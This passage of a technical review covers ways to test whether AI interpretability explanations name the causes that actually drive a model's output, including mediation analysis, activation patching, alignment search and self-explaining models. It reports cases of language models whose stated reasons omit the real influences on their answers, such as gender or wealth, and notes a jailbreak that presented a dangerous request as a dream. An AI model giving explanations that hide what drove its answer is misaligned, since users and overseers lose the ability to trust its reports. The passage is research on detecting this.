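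Pando avoids the problem with random rules, and CHIVE reduces it by concentrating on behaviour that surprised the investigator. But in these tests, a predictor can still succeed with an explanation that names the wrong cause. If every X-ray with the hospital's tag also came from a portable scanner, "the classifier detects portable scanners" would predict its output as well as "the classifier detects the tag". To tell which is right, someone has to vary the tag and the scanner separately.

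## Testing whether the named cause carries the effect

Adding the hospital's tag to an X-ray and changing nothing else shows how much the tag affects the pneumonia classifier's output, but not which parts of the model carry the effect. Suppose the classifier is a hybrid concept model, with a score named "opacity" (a whitish area on the lung) alongside some unnamed activations. For a tagged image, it predicts pneumonia, and the explanation is the high opacity score. The tag may have affected the prediction by raising that score or by changing the unnamed activations. Mediation analysis measures how much of the effect passed through each.

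### Direct and indirect effects

The analysis needs a *treatment*, a *mediator* and an *outcome*. Here the treatment is whether the tag is present (*t* = 1) or absent (*t* = 0), the mediator is the opacity score, and the outcome is the predicted probability of pneumonia. Write *M*(*t*) for the score that the classifier computes under treatment *t*, and *Y*(*t*, *m*) for the outcome when the treatment is *t* and someone sets the score to *m*. The *total effect* of the tag is

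TE = E[ *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)) ].

The *natural direct effect* adds the tag but keeps the score at its value without the tag:

NDE = E[ *Y*(1, *M*(0)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)) ].

The *natural indirect effect* leaves the tag out but gives the score the value it would have had with the tag:

NIE = E[ *Y*(0, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(0)) ].

With invented numbers, the four combinations might look like this.

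| Tag | Opacity score | Predicted probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | As without the tag | 0.40 |
| Present | As without the tag | 0.64 |
| Absent | As with the tag | 0.46 |
| Present | As with the tag | 0.70 |

The tag's total effect is 0.30, of which 0.24 is direct and 0.06 passes through the opacity score. The route named in the explanation therefore carried only a fifth of the effect.

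Medical researchers can't observe how a patient would fare if they took a drug but their blood pressure stayed what it would have been without the drug, so they have to estimate this from other patients. Researchers studying a neural network can produce the two middle rows by running the classifier and overwriting the score.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because raising the score has the same effect with and without the tag. If the third row were 0.42 instead of 0.46, the indirect effect would be 0.02 and the two effects would add up to 0.26, which is 0.04 short of the total. That 0.04 is an interaction, which appears only when the tag and the higher score occur together. Some researchers measure the indirect effect with the treatment present, as E[*Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0))]. This version and the direct effect always add up to the total, because the *Y*(1,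 *M*(0)) terms cancel, but it counts the interaction as part of the indirect effect.

Even the 0.06 that went through the score is not evidence that the classifier responds to opacities, because a tag caused the change in the score, as in concept leakage. To test whether real opacities matter, a researcher would need a different treatment, such as painting a realistic opacity onto the lung.

### Concepts as mediators

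Most concept models have many named scores. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, use a version of mediation analysis designed for several mediators. The *interventional indirect effect* of concept *j* changes only that concept and keeps the others at their old values:

IEⱼ = E[ *Y*(1, *M*ⱼ(1), *M*ᵣ(0)) − *Y*(1, *M*ⱼ(0), *M*ᵣ(0)) ],

where *r* stands for the remaining concepts. The total effect is then

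TE = DE + Σⱼ IEⱼ + IE_μ,

where DE is the direct effect and IE_μ collects the interactions among mediators. If an output rises by 0.5 only when two scores are both high, changing either score alone does nothing. Both indirect effects are zero, and the whole 0.5 goes into IE_μ. The method does not require researchers to know whether one concept influences another.

Rountree and colleagues also use these effects to train a system, CCW-Net, that wraps an existing network. Its structural model, which lists what causes what, is a chain:

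*X* → *Z* → *M* → *Ŷ*.

The frozen network computes its last internal layer, *Z*, from the input *X*. A new encoder turns *Z* into concept representations *M*, and a new final part turns those into the output *Ŷ*. Each concept has its own vector, whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction can show how it appears. The output depends on the input only through *M*, so the direct effect of *X* on *Ŷ* is zero by design. This is true of the wrapper, but the original network's final layer could have used *Z* differently.

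Training adds four penalties to the usual task and concept losses. Let *g*ⱼ be the change in output when concept *j* is switched on and all the other vectors are zero.

- *Necessity*: if a concept is absent, replacing its vector with one that represents its presence should not change the output.
- *Sufficiency*: the output with all vectors at zero, plus *g*ⱼ for every concept that is present, should equal the correct output.
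- *Independence*: the sum of *g*ⱼ over all concepts should equal the actual change from the all-zero output.
- *Presence*: if *n* concepts are present, each *g*ⱼ should be at least 1/*n* of the total change.

Necessity is an odd requirement, since switching on "climb" ought to change what an aircraft does. In the two tasks where Rountree and colleagues used these penalties, the concepts are mutually exclusive, so the necessity penalty applies to impossible combinations such as climbing and diving at once. The final part of the model can satisfy the penalty by ignoring the extra concept in those cases.

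One of these tasks was to follow another aircraft in a flight simulator, with the concepts "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive". The other was a driving game with the concepts "straight", "left" and "right". A third experiment used the bird photographs in CUB, without the four penalties. The table shows how much of the measured effect on the output came from concepts labeled as present.

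| Task | Earlier concept model | CCW-Net without the penalties | CCW-Net with the penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 50.0% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
| Driving | 33.1% | 87.5% | 89.8% |
| Birds | 41.6% | 91.3% | not tested |

The earlier models predicted concepts with 90% to 98% accuracy, so accurate concept scores did not guarantee that the output depended on the right concepts. Most of the improvement came from CCW-Net's architecture, in which a zero vector contributes nothing of its own to the output. In the driving game, the wrapper's squared error was 0.0419, compared with 0.0015 for the earlier model, though both could drive the track. Giving each concept 16 numbers instead of one reduced the error to 0.0025, but the share from present concepts was then 75.3%.

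To calculate the percentages for the aircraft task, the researchers compared similar inputs that differed in one label, for example "lead pursuit" and "lag pursuit". They then measured how far the "climb" and "dive" vectors moved the output, leaving out the two vectors whose labels had changed. A high percentage therefore means that absent concepts had little influence, not that the change from lead to lag pursuit passed through the vectors with those names. If the "climb" vector carried information about the type of pursuit (inter-concept leakage), its effect would raise the score whenever the aircraft was climbing.

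The comparison on birds also has weaknesses. In the earlier model, absent attributes had more effect in total than present ones, but only about 7 of the 112 attributes are present on average, so each present attribute had about ten times the effect of each absent one. The concept loss had a weight of 1.0 in CCW-Net and 0.01 in the earlier model, which may account for some of the difference. The frozen network had already been trained on about 80% of the test images, which probably inflated the concept accuracies.

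The most worrying result, reported in an appendix, is that a placebo concept added to the aircraft task carried 28% of the effect in the main version of CCW-Net, more than the 20% it would carry if all five concepts contributed equally. Without the four penalties, it carried 98%, so the penalties helped a great deal but did not stop the model from using a concept that should not have mattered. Wrong labels also did damage that could not be seen in concept accuracy. In a larger version, corrupting 10% of the labels reduced the share of the effect carried by present concepts from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy hardly changed.

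### Comparing causes with stated reasons

Researchers can test a language model's explanation of its own answer by changing the question, since the explanation has no list of scores to overwrite. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the 26-year-old woman over the 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When they swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender.

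To look for such cases systematically, they used GPT-4o to list the concepts in a question and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The model under study answered each version 50 times. The *causal concept effect* is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its answers after and before the change:

CE = average of KL( answers to the changed question ‖ answers to the original ).

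GPT-4o also judged how often the explanations implied that each concept had influenced the answer. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between these rates and the causal effects, so it is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects. Matton and colleagues used a statistical model that pools information from similar concepts and questions to reduce noise.

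They tested three models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models, and individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked who was generally incompetent. The models nearly always answered that this could not be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. For GPT-4o, wealth had an effect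 of 0.64 but never appeared in the explanations, while the men's tasks had an effect of 0.03 and appeared in all of them. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training taught the models to avoid judgements about social groups, and that the explanations hid its influence.

In a medical question about a patient who seemed to have an eating disorder, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, 0.32, but Claude never mentioned it. Claude nearly always mentioned her vital signs and refusal of treatment, which had effects of 0.07 and 0.10.

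The scores for single questions are less reliable. On the bake-sale question, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude's answers, so the question's score of 0.45 depends on differences too small to show in the rounded figures. The method also measures a concept's total effect, not how that effect comes about. If the patient's mental state mattered because it made her condition seem less severe, an explanation that cited severity could correctly identify the mediator and still lose points for omitting the mental state.

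GPT-4o's list of concepts only provides candidate causes to test, but it can still limit the result because any cause missing from the list goes untested.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* is mediation analysis inside a network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the procedure with an example:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activation of one component.
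2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the stored one.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

The change of landmark is the treatment, the component's activation is the mediator, and the answer is the outcome. The run in step 2 corresponds to *Y*(0, *M*(1)), so comparing it with an ordinary run on the Colosseum prompt gives the natural indirect effect.

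*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a related experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state first, or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers analysed the prompt with a more readable substitute for the model, which uses 30 million learned features in place of the original neurons. In the substitute, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

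The researchers then intervened on Claude itself, suppressing the Texas features and activating the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. If the features labelled "Texas" had represented something else, such as cities in general, this swap would probably not have produced California's capital.

The experiment shows that information about the state can determine the answer, but not how much of the original answer depended on that information. Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route. They also chose how strongly to activate the new features, and some other swaps needed stronger activation, so the intervention did not simply set the mediator to the value it would have had with another city. Steering a model with an edited description of its activation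 has the same limitation.

Šekrst and Geld regard the Dallas experiment as the best available standard for checking an explanation, because its result is the original model's answer. A substitute that misrepresented the model would tend to predict effects that do not occur. But the features the researchers changed still belong to the substitute, so the original model may not contain matching ones.

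### Confounders and unnatural states

Estimates of indirect effects can be wrong if something else influences both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose a researcher only compares images with high and low opacity scores, rather than overwriting the score. Brightness might raise the score and also affect the prediction through the unnamed activations. Unless the researcher accounts for brightness, the effect attributed to the score will include the effect of brightness through those activations.

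Setting the mediator directly avoids this problem. Rountree and colleagues prove that their wrapper has no such confounding, because its final part receives only the concept vectors and any randomness in it is independent of the earlier parts. Their estimates still require similar inputs with the relevant labels, and where none is close enough, they use the nearest one. They also assume that the list of concepts covers the main causes of the output. The proof concerns the effect of a vector on the wrapper's output, so it doesn't show that the "climb" vector tracks whether the aircraft is climbing.

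The treatment can also change more than researchers intend. Matton and colleagues assume they can change one concept without affecting another, but acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Removing a patient's pregnancy from a medical question, for instance, may also remove the only evidence that the patient is a woman.

An intervention can also put the model into a state it never normally reaches. In *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer to patch in activations from real alternative inputs. Each component then takes a value it could actually have, which is not guaranteed when researchers add noise or set an activation to a constant. But the combination of values may still be unnatural. In the X-ray example, the score without the tag and the image with the tag each occur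 in ordinary runs, but never together.

The alternative input also determines what the test measures. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the right answer is "Mary". Mueller and colleagues point out that if the alternative input replaces her name with a random one, the test measures how the model chooses Mary over that random name, not how it chooses Mary over John. The researcher chooses the alternative input, so this choice is part of the outside information *s*.

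### Backup routes

A common way to test a route is to block it and see whether the output changes. This fails when the model has another route that can take over. Suppose the output is the larger of two signals, both equal to 1. Blocking either one leaves the output at 1, although blocking both would reduce it to 0.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found this in models that answer questions about pictures. Information from a picture can reach the final token, where the model produces its answer, by a direct route. It can also go first to the tokens of the question and from there to the final token. The researchers ran a model on two pictures with the same question but different answers, and copied activations from one run into the other. They measured the result as

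restoration = ( *P*_patched − *P*_original ) / ( *P*_other − *P*_original ),

where each *P* is the probability of the other picture's answer. This is the indirect effect divided by the total effect. If that probability is 0.05 for the original picture and 0.85 for the other one, and patching raises it from 0.05 to 0.65, the restoration is 0.75.

They also patched all the question's tokens at every layer, so that the question carried information from one picture and the image tokens carried information from the other. In separate tests, they blocked each route. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-4B on ordinary photographs.

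| Task | Answers that followed the question's tokens | Accuracy change with the direct route blocked | Accuracy change with the route from image to question blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Relate two objects' positions | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
| Locate one object | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

When the two routes disagreed in object naming, the model almost always followed the direct one, yet blocking that route did not hurt its performance. A researcher who only blocked the route would have concluded that it was unimportant. In another test, the researchers replaced the picture with random noise and supplied the question's tokens from a run with the real picture. The model still named the object correctly 81.9% of the time, so the question's tokens contained enough information to answer, even though the model normally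 prioritized the image.

Salazar and colleagues conclude that blocking shows what a model can do without a route, while patching between two real pictures shows which route it uses. That route can vary with the input. When the model had to locate a single coloured shape on a plain background, none of its answers followed the question's tokens, compared with 89.9% for photographs. Listing the possible answers in the prompt also shifted object naming towards the route through the question. A test of the X-ray classifier's opacity score could likewise give different results for images from different hospitals.

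### Directions that create an effect

Researchers often want to patch something smaller than a whole component, such as a single direction in its activations. For a direction *v* of length 1, patching from input *A* into input *B* gives

*h*_patched = *h*_B + (*p*_A − *p*_B)*v*,

where *p*_A and *p*_B measure how far each activation extends along *v*. Makelov and colleagues show that this can change the model's answer even if the model never uses *v* to make the decision.

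Consider an activation with two numbers. The first distinguishes the two inputs, but no later part of the network reads it. The second can change the output, but it is 0 for both inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction *disconnected* and the second *dormant*. Let *h*_A = (1, 0) and *h*_B = (−1, 0), and patch along the diagonal, *v* = (1, 1)/√2. Then *p*_A − *p*_B = √2, and

*h*_patched = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

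The second number is now 1, so the output changes. The patch has switched on a pathway that neither input used, so this change is not evidence that the diagonal carries the distinction between *A* and *B*. Replacing the whole activation with *h*_A, or patching along the second direction alone, would have left the second number at 0 and the output unchanged. A direction is therefore suspect if patching it changes the output when patching the whole component does not, or if removing its disconnected part eliminates the effect.

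Makelov and colleagues found such directions in real language models, both in a task like the one with Mary and John and in the recall of facts. They expect these directions to be common in the layers between two components that pass information to each other. They think it unlikely that so many layers instead contain two signals that normally cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them.

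The same mechanism may explain why other researchers found that a small change to a layer's weights could alter a fact that the model recalled, even if the layer did not seem to store that fact. Makelov and colleagues show that such an edit has roughly the same effect as patching one direction, so it too could work through a dormant pathway.

They do not reject patching altogether. In the task with names, they also found a direction that seemed to represent the names' positions, and confirmed it by examining how other components used it. The risk is greatest when a computer searches for whichever direction produces the desired output, because the search scores a direction the same whether it uses an existing pathway or creates a new one.

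### Alignment maps that fit any network

*Distributed alignment search*, or DAS, carries out such a search to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Researchers specify the algorithm's intermediate variables, and DAS learns a reversible *alignment map* φ that rearranges an activation so that each variable has its own block of numbers. To test a variable, they replace its block with the one from another input and convert the result back:

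*h*_patched = φ⁻¹( φ(*h*_B), with the variable's block taken from φ(*h*_A) ).

The score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is how often the network's output after the replacement matches the algorithm's output after the same replacement. In MIB's comparison of ways to locate variables, DAS did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons.

DAS normally uses a linear map, but nothing in the underlying theory requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on the map, one can match any network to any algorithm for the same task, under these conditions:

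- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every layer preserves all the information in the input.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Because the activation still identifies the input, a sufficiently complex map can compute which output the algorithm requires. Some activation leads to that output, so the map can produce that activation. The network doesn't need to compute the algorithm's intermediate variables.

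The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. They therefore tested whether such a map could be learned and would work on new inputs. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm first finds the order of the names and then picks the right one. With a flexible, non-linear map, Pythia language models with random weights scored 100%, although they could not do the task at all. On another task, comparing pairs of inputs, a small random network scored over 80%.

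The non-linear map failed when the proposed algorithm had to copy the first input into a variable. Accuracy stayed around 50% even for a trained network, apparently because the map was too small. Still, a high score from a flexible map is not enough to show that a network implements an algorithm.

Here, outside information enters through the test. DAS trains the map on the outputs of the researcher's algorithm, so both the algorithm and the map belong in *s*. Like a large probe, a powerful map can learn to supply the structure it is supposed to find.

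Random networks again provide a control. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a map with eight layers scored nearly 100% from the start of training, when the model's weights were random, to the end, so its score gave no information about what the model had learned. Linear maps came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly as it got better at the task. But using only linear maps assumes that the model stores its variables linearly, and there is evidence that some models store some concepts in other ways. A linear map could miss those variables, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much more complexity to allow.

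## Designs that keep the explanation tied to the computation

Control tests and interventions catch bad explanations after they are produced. Developers can also design the explainer, or even the explained model, so that outside information has less influence on the cause given in the explanation. Each of these designs has drawbacks, and the tests are still needed with all of them.

### Withholding labels and source text

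The simplest design gives the interpretability tool as little information as possible beyond what the explained model had. An attribution for the predicted class doesn't need the correct label, and a natural language autoencoder's verbalizer never receives the source text. REAL-X still learns from labels, but its separately trained predictor makes it harder for the selector to pass on label information through its choice of features.

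Some classifiers produce their own explanation without any outside text. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) describes an image classifier whose score for a class is a sum of terms for the parts of a picture and for pairs of parts. On all 5,794 test photographs from CUB, the terms added up to the score with an error of at most 0.000015, which is rounding error. When the researchers randomized the class prototypes, the learned patterns that stand for each species, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 1.5%, and the rank correlation with the original explanations fell from 1 to 0. But the classifier was almost certain to pass this test, because terms that add up to a score have to change when the score does.

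Withholding material from the explainer at run time does not prevent text inversion or remove what the explainer learned in training. An exact sum over parts avoids both problems, but readers must still work out why a part, such as a beak, mattered.

### Candidates from the text, scores from the activation

Outside knowledge may supply the words of an explanation but should not determine which cause it names. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) therefore separates identifying the cause from describing it. Its method, *Concept Lens*, can build on the *J-lens*, which ranks single tokens by how strongly an activation favours them in the model's later output.

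One of their prompts asks the model to name the boundary around an object whose gravity can trap light. The answer is "event horizon", and a model would presumably identify a black hole on the way. The J-lens ranks "black" eighth at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, but it can't show whether the word belongs to "black hole" or "black coffee". Concept Lens continues as follows:

1. Take tokens from the J-lens ranking as possible first tokens, and let the model complete each one with the prompt in view. "Black" might become "black hole".
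2. Put each candidate *C* into a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. Record the activations on the sentence about Paris and subtract their usual values. The remainder, *v*_C, is a direction for the concept.
3. Compare this direction with the activation *h* under inspection.

Apart from a factor that is the same for every candidate, the score is

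cos( *N*(*Jv*_C), *N*(*Jh*) ),

where *J* is a matrix that estimates how a change at this layer carries through to the final layer, and *N* is the model's last normalisation step. The prompt's text can suggest a candidate, but how likely the model was to write that candidate does not enter the score.

Gong and colleagues checked this by swapping activations between pairs of prompts that ask for the same property of two different concepts. For each pair, they pooled the candidates into one list, kept that list and every *v*_C fixed, and replaced only *h* with the activation from the partner prompt. The table shows how often a prompt's own concept was among the ten best candidates.

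| Explained model | With the prompt's own activation | With the partner's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 88.2% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 73.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.0% | 4.2% |

The pooled lists had at most 50 candidates, so a random order would put the right one in the top ten at least 20% of the time. The ranking clearly follows the activation. But the right concept came first for only 5% to 13% of the prompts, so a user who reads just the top entry will usually see a different concept.

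An explanation can also follow the activation and still add little to what the text provides. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues ranked candidates against the model's whole vocabulary by how likely the model was to write them after the prompt, which amounts to a text-only baseline. On Llama-3.1-8B, the baseline put the right concept in the top ten for 70.6% of the prompts, compared with 98.3% for Concept Lens. On the three largest models the gap was only 2 to 4 points, even though the score for Concept Lens could use its best layer.

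Unlike a text-only ranking, Concept Lens supplies a direction to intervene on. The researchers removed the direction for a prompt's own concept from the model's activations and added the partner's. The partner's answer then appeared among the model's ten most likely next tokens in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions of the same size.

This design can't select a concept that nobody has proposed. The right concept reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of the prompts when the researchers added it to the list, but for 23% to 62% when the method had to find it unaided. An explainer for chest X-rays that takes its candidates from radiologists' reports would have the same weakness, because radiologists don't list hospital tags among their findings.

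### Answers that pass through a few concepts

Hard concepts and leakage penalties limit what a concept model's own scores can carry. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, apply a similar limit to a separate explainer. Its *encoder* has a dictionary of 32,768 directions. For each token, it measures the activation *a* along all of them, keeps the 16 largest values and sets the rest to zero:

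*a*′ = *W*_out TopK( *W*_in *a* + *b* ).

The *decoder*, which starts as a copy of the explained model, receives only *a*′ and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to choose concepts that suit many questions.

The first stage of training needs no labels. The explained model reads 32 tokens of web text, the encoder compresses its activations on the last 16, and the decoder predicts the next 16 tokens. Huang and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about a user, such as marital status.

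When tested on kinds of assumption it had not been trained on, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA verbalizer that could read the whole activation. Results on harder tasks were mixed. In one task, a prompt tricked Llama-3.1-8B into giving dangerous instructions, and the decoder had to describe what the model was about to do. When the trick presented the request as a dream, the decoder succeeded about half the time and every other method less than 30% of the time. With a more complicated trick, letting the decoder read the whole activation more than tripled its success rate, so the narrow channel had blocked information the decoder needed.

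The best evidence that the decoder reads activations comes from a test it could not pass by text inversion. Huang and colleagues added the direction for a concept, such as denim, to the activations on the message "Hi." and asked what the model was thinking about. The decoder named the concept much more often than LatentQA or the explained model did.

The 16 concepts for each token could carry enough information to identify the token itself. There are about 2¹⁹⁶ ways to choose 16 directions from 32,768, so the choice alone can carry up to 196 bits per token, while identifying a token in Llama's vocabulary takes only 17. Training to predict the next words also favours keeping information about the current ones, so the decoder could still recover the input text and answer from it.

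The design does give auditors a short list of concepts behind each answer to inspect. When asked whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself when refusing harmful requests, the decoder mentioned legal liability about half the time, though Llama usually cited the user's safety. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a label that mentioned legal contexts. But the same label begins with "tokens like '.'". A concept that responds to full stops could be active on almost any prompt, so the count means little without the same count for harmless requests.

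A second case, Llama's frequent error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9, has better support. Times and dates appeared in about 30% of the decoder's answers about such comparisons, and date-related concepts were active in more than 90% of cases. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing date-related neurons corrected the error, which is much stronger evidence than the agreement between the decoder and the labels.

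### Models that explain themselves

Verbalizers usually start as copies of the explained model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tested whether a copy really makes a better explainer than another model. They trained explainers to predict the results of three existing interpretability methods:

- *Feature descriptions*: given a direction from a sparse autoencoder, describe the text that activates it.
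- *Activation patching*: given the sentence "Paris is the capital of" and an activation from a sentence about Rome, predict whether patching it in would change the model's answer, and to what.
- *Input ablation*: given a multiple-choice question that ends with "Hint: A", predict how the model's answer would change without the hint.

In the first task, the explained model was Llama-3.1-8B. Each score is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the real activations and those a separate model predicts from a description. The researchers trained the explainers only on autoencoder features, so the last two columns test whether the explainers work on inputs unlike those they were trained on. Explainers with a different activation format from Llama's also learned a converter.

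| Explainer | Autoencoder features | Whole activations | Differences between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, converter trained in advance | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

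The copy did better than a model almost nine times its size and learned from less data. With 0.8% of the training features, it reached 71% of its final score on another measure, while Qwen reached 35% of its own final score, which was lower.

For patching, the table shows how often the explainer predicted the outcome exactly.

| Explained model | Copy with the activation | Copy without the activation | Other model with the activation |
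|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 59.9% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 45.2% | 41.7% |

The third task did not fit the pattern, because Qwen predicted the effect of removing the hint on Llama's answers 33.1% of the time, while Llama managed only 18.2% for its own. Li, Guo and colleagues point out that each model was still better at predicting itself than at predicting the other. Qwen scored 62.7% on itself and 33.1% on Llama. Part of that gap could arise because Qwen's answers are easier to predict, but this would not explain why Llama also did slightly better on itself (18.2%) than on Qwen (14.6%).

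### Access to internals or shared knowledge

Li, Guo and colleagues attribute the copy's advantage partly to privileged access to its own internals, but similarity between the explainer and the explained model accounts for their results at least as well. Llama-3-8B has its own weights and no special access to Llama-3.1-8B, yet it explained that model as well as the copy did. The two have nearly the same architecture and training, so their activations and knowledge are probably similar. Training the converter in advance also helped the 70-billion-weight model considerably, which suggests that much of its difficulty was in translation. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make the same point more generally in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, arguing that a model already works in its own format, while any other explainer has to learn it.

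In the patching results, Qwen's copy led Llama by 9.9 points with the activation and by 5.8 without it, so only roughly 4.1 points of its lead depended on receiving the activation. The rest probably reflects what the copy knows about how Qwen completes such sentences. A copy can also work out the original's answer by processing the question the same way, which tells a user how the model behaves without reading the activation being inspected.

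Singh and colleagues found that some results earlier taken as evidence for introspection could be obtained without access to the model's internals. In one study, models had to predict whether their stored knowledge or a false statement in the prompt would dominate in their activations. Gemma-3-27B predicted the category correctly 48% of the time on one version of the task. A simple classifier reached 57% using only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and the false capital "Rome".

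A follow-up by some of the same researchers separates access from shared knowledge more cleanly. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answers would change without a hint, using labels from the model as it was before this training. They minimised

explanation loss + λ KL( original answers ‖ current answers ),

where the second term discourages the model's behaviour from changing. It changed somewhat anyway, so for some questions the training labels described the old model and were wrong about the new one. In 79% of these cases, the explanation matched the new model's behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgements that depended on whether the user told the story in the first person, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role.

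Neither shared knowledge nor the labels can easily explain this, because the old and new models share almost all their knowledge and the labels favoured the old model. Patching also supports this conclusion, since activations that changed the answer also changed the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89. Without the second term, the correlation fell to 0.53 and the explanations matched the old model better than the new one.

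Guo and colleagues also trained Qwen on labels from Llama, which agreed with Qwen's own only 53% of the time. Qwen's explanations still described its own behaviour better than Llama's, though their accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. The method therefore tolerates a good deal of wrong outside information. However, each model learned to explain only one kind of cue, in fixed wording, and the explanations predict behaviour without identifying the mechanism behind it.

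*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but is neither universal nor reliable. It cites a finding that models predict their own sampling temperature, a setting for how random their output is, no better than they predict other models'. Choosing an unrelated explainer may not avoid this problem, because Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest that a verbalizer may need the same training data as the model it inspects. A copy of the explained model is probably the best explainer available, but developers then need a separate control for what the copy already knows, such as changing the explained model but not the copy.

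### Training the explained model to be readable

Flow-NLA and the improved activation oracles change how the explainer learns, but neither can make it correctly report something that the activation does not contain. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found signs of this problem in Anthropic's released natural language autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time, with false alternatives, and only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This test misses some claims that matter, but a probe also recovered specific facts from the activations much less accurately than the general topic.

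Dingeto's remedy is *decodability supervision*, which trains the explained model to keep chosen facts where a simple probe can find them. During training, small linear classifiers called heads try to read these facts from an activation *h*, and their error becomes part of the model's own loss:

*L* = *L*_language + *w L*_heads(*h*, *y*).

Here *y* holds the correct labels, such as which of 64 chosen words appeared in the recent text, and *w* sets how much they count. The labels shape the model's weights, so the information becomes part of what the model computes. Dingeto measures success with new probes trained afterwards, to check that the information isn't encoded in a way that only the original heads can read.

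The first tests used artificial stories and market scenes, where every fact was known. In all five runs, ordinary autoencoders developed private codes, using false words that their own reconstructor relied on but that were of little use to a reconstructor trained separately. After decodability supervision, new autoencoders stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The model's language loss rose by only 0.001 nats.

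The results for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, were less complete.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With decodability supervision |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of a new probe for the 64 words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
| Share of words stated by a verbalizer that were correct | 6% | 44% |
| AUC of a probe for telling true claims from false ones | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| The same, when an adversary chose the false claims | 0.51 | 0.95 |

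The adversary replaced true words in a description with false ones that barely changed the reconstruction score. Anyone who trusted that score would miss the false claims, but the replacements could not alter the activation, which the probe reads directly. More than half the verbalizer's words were still wrong, so Dingeto recommends treating its text as proposals to check with the probe. Concept Lens divides the work similarly.

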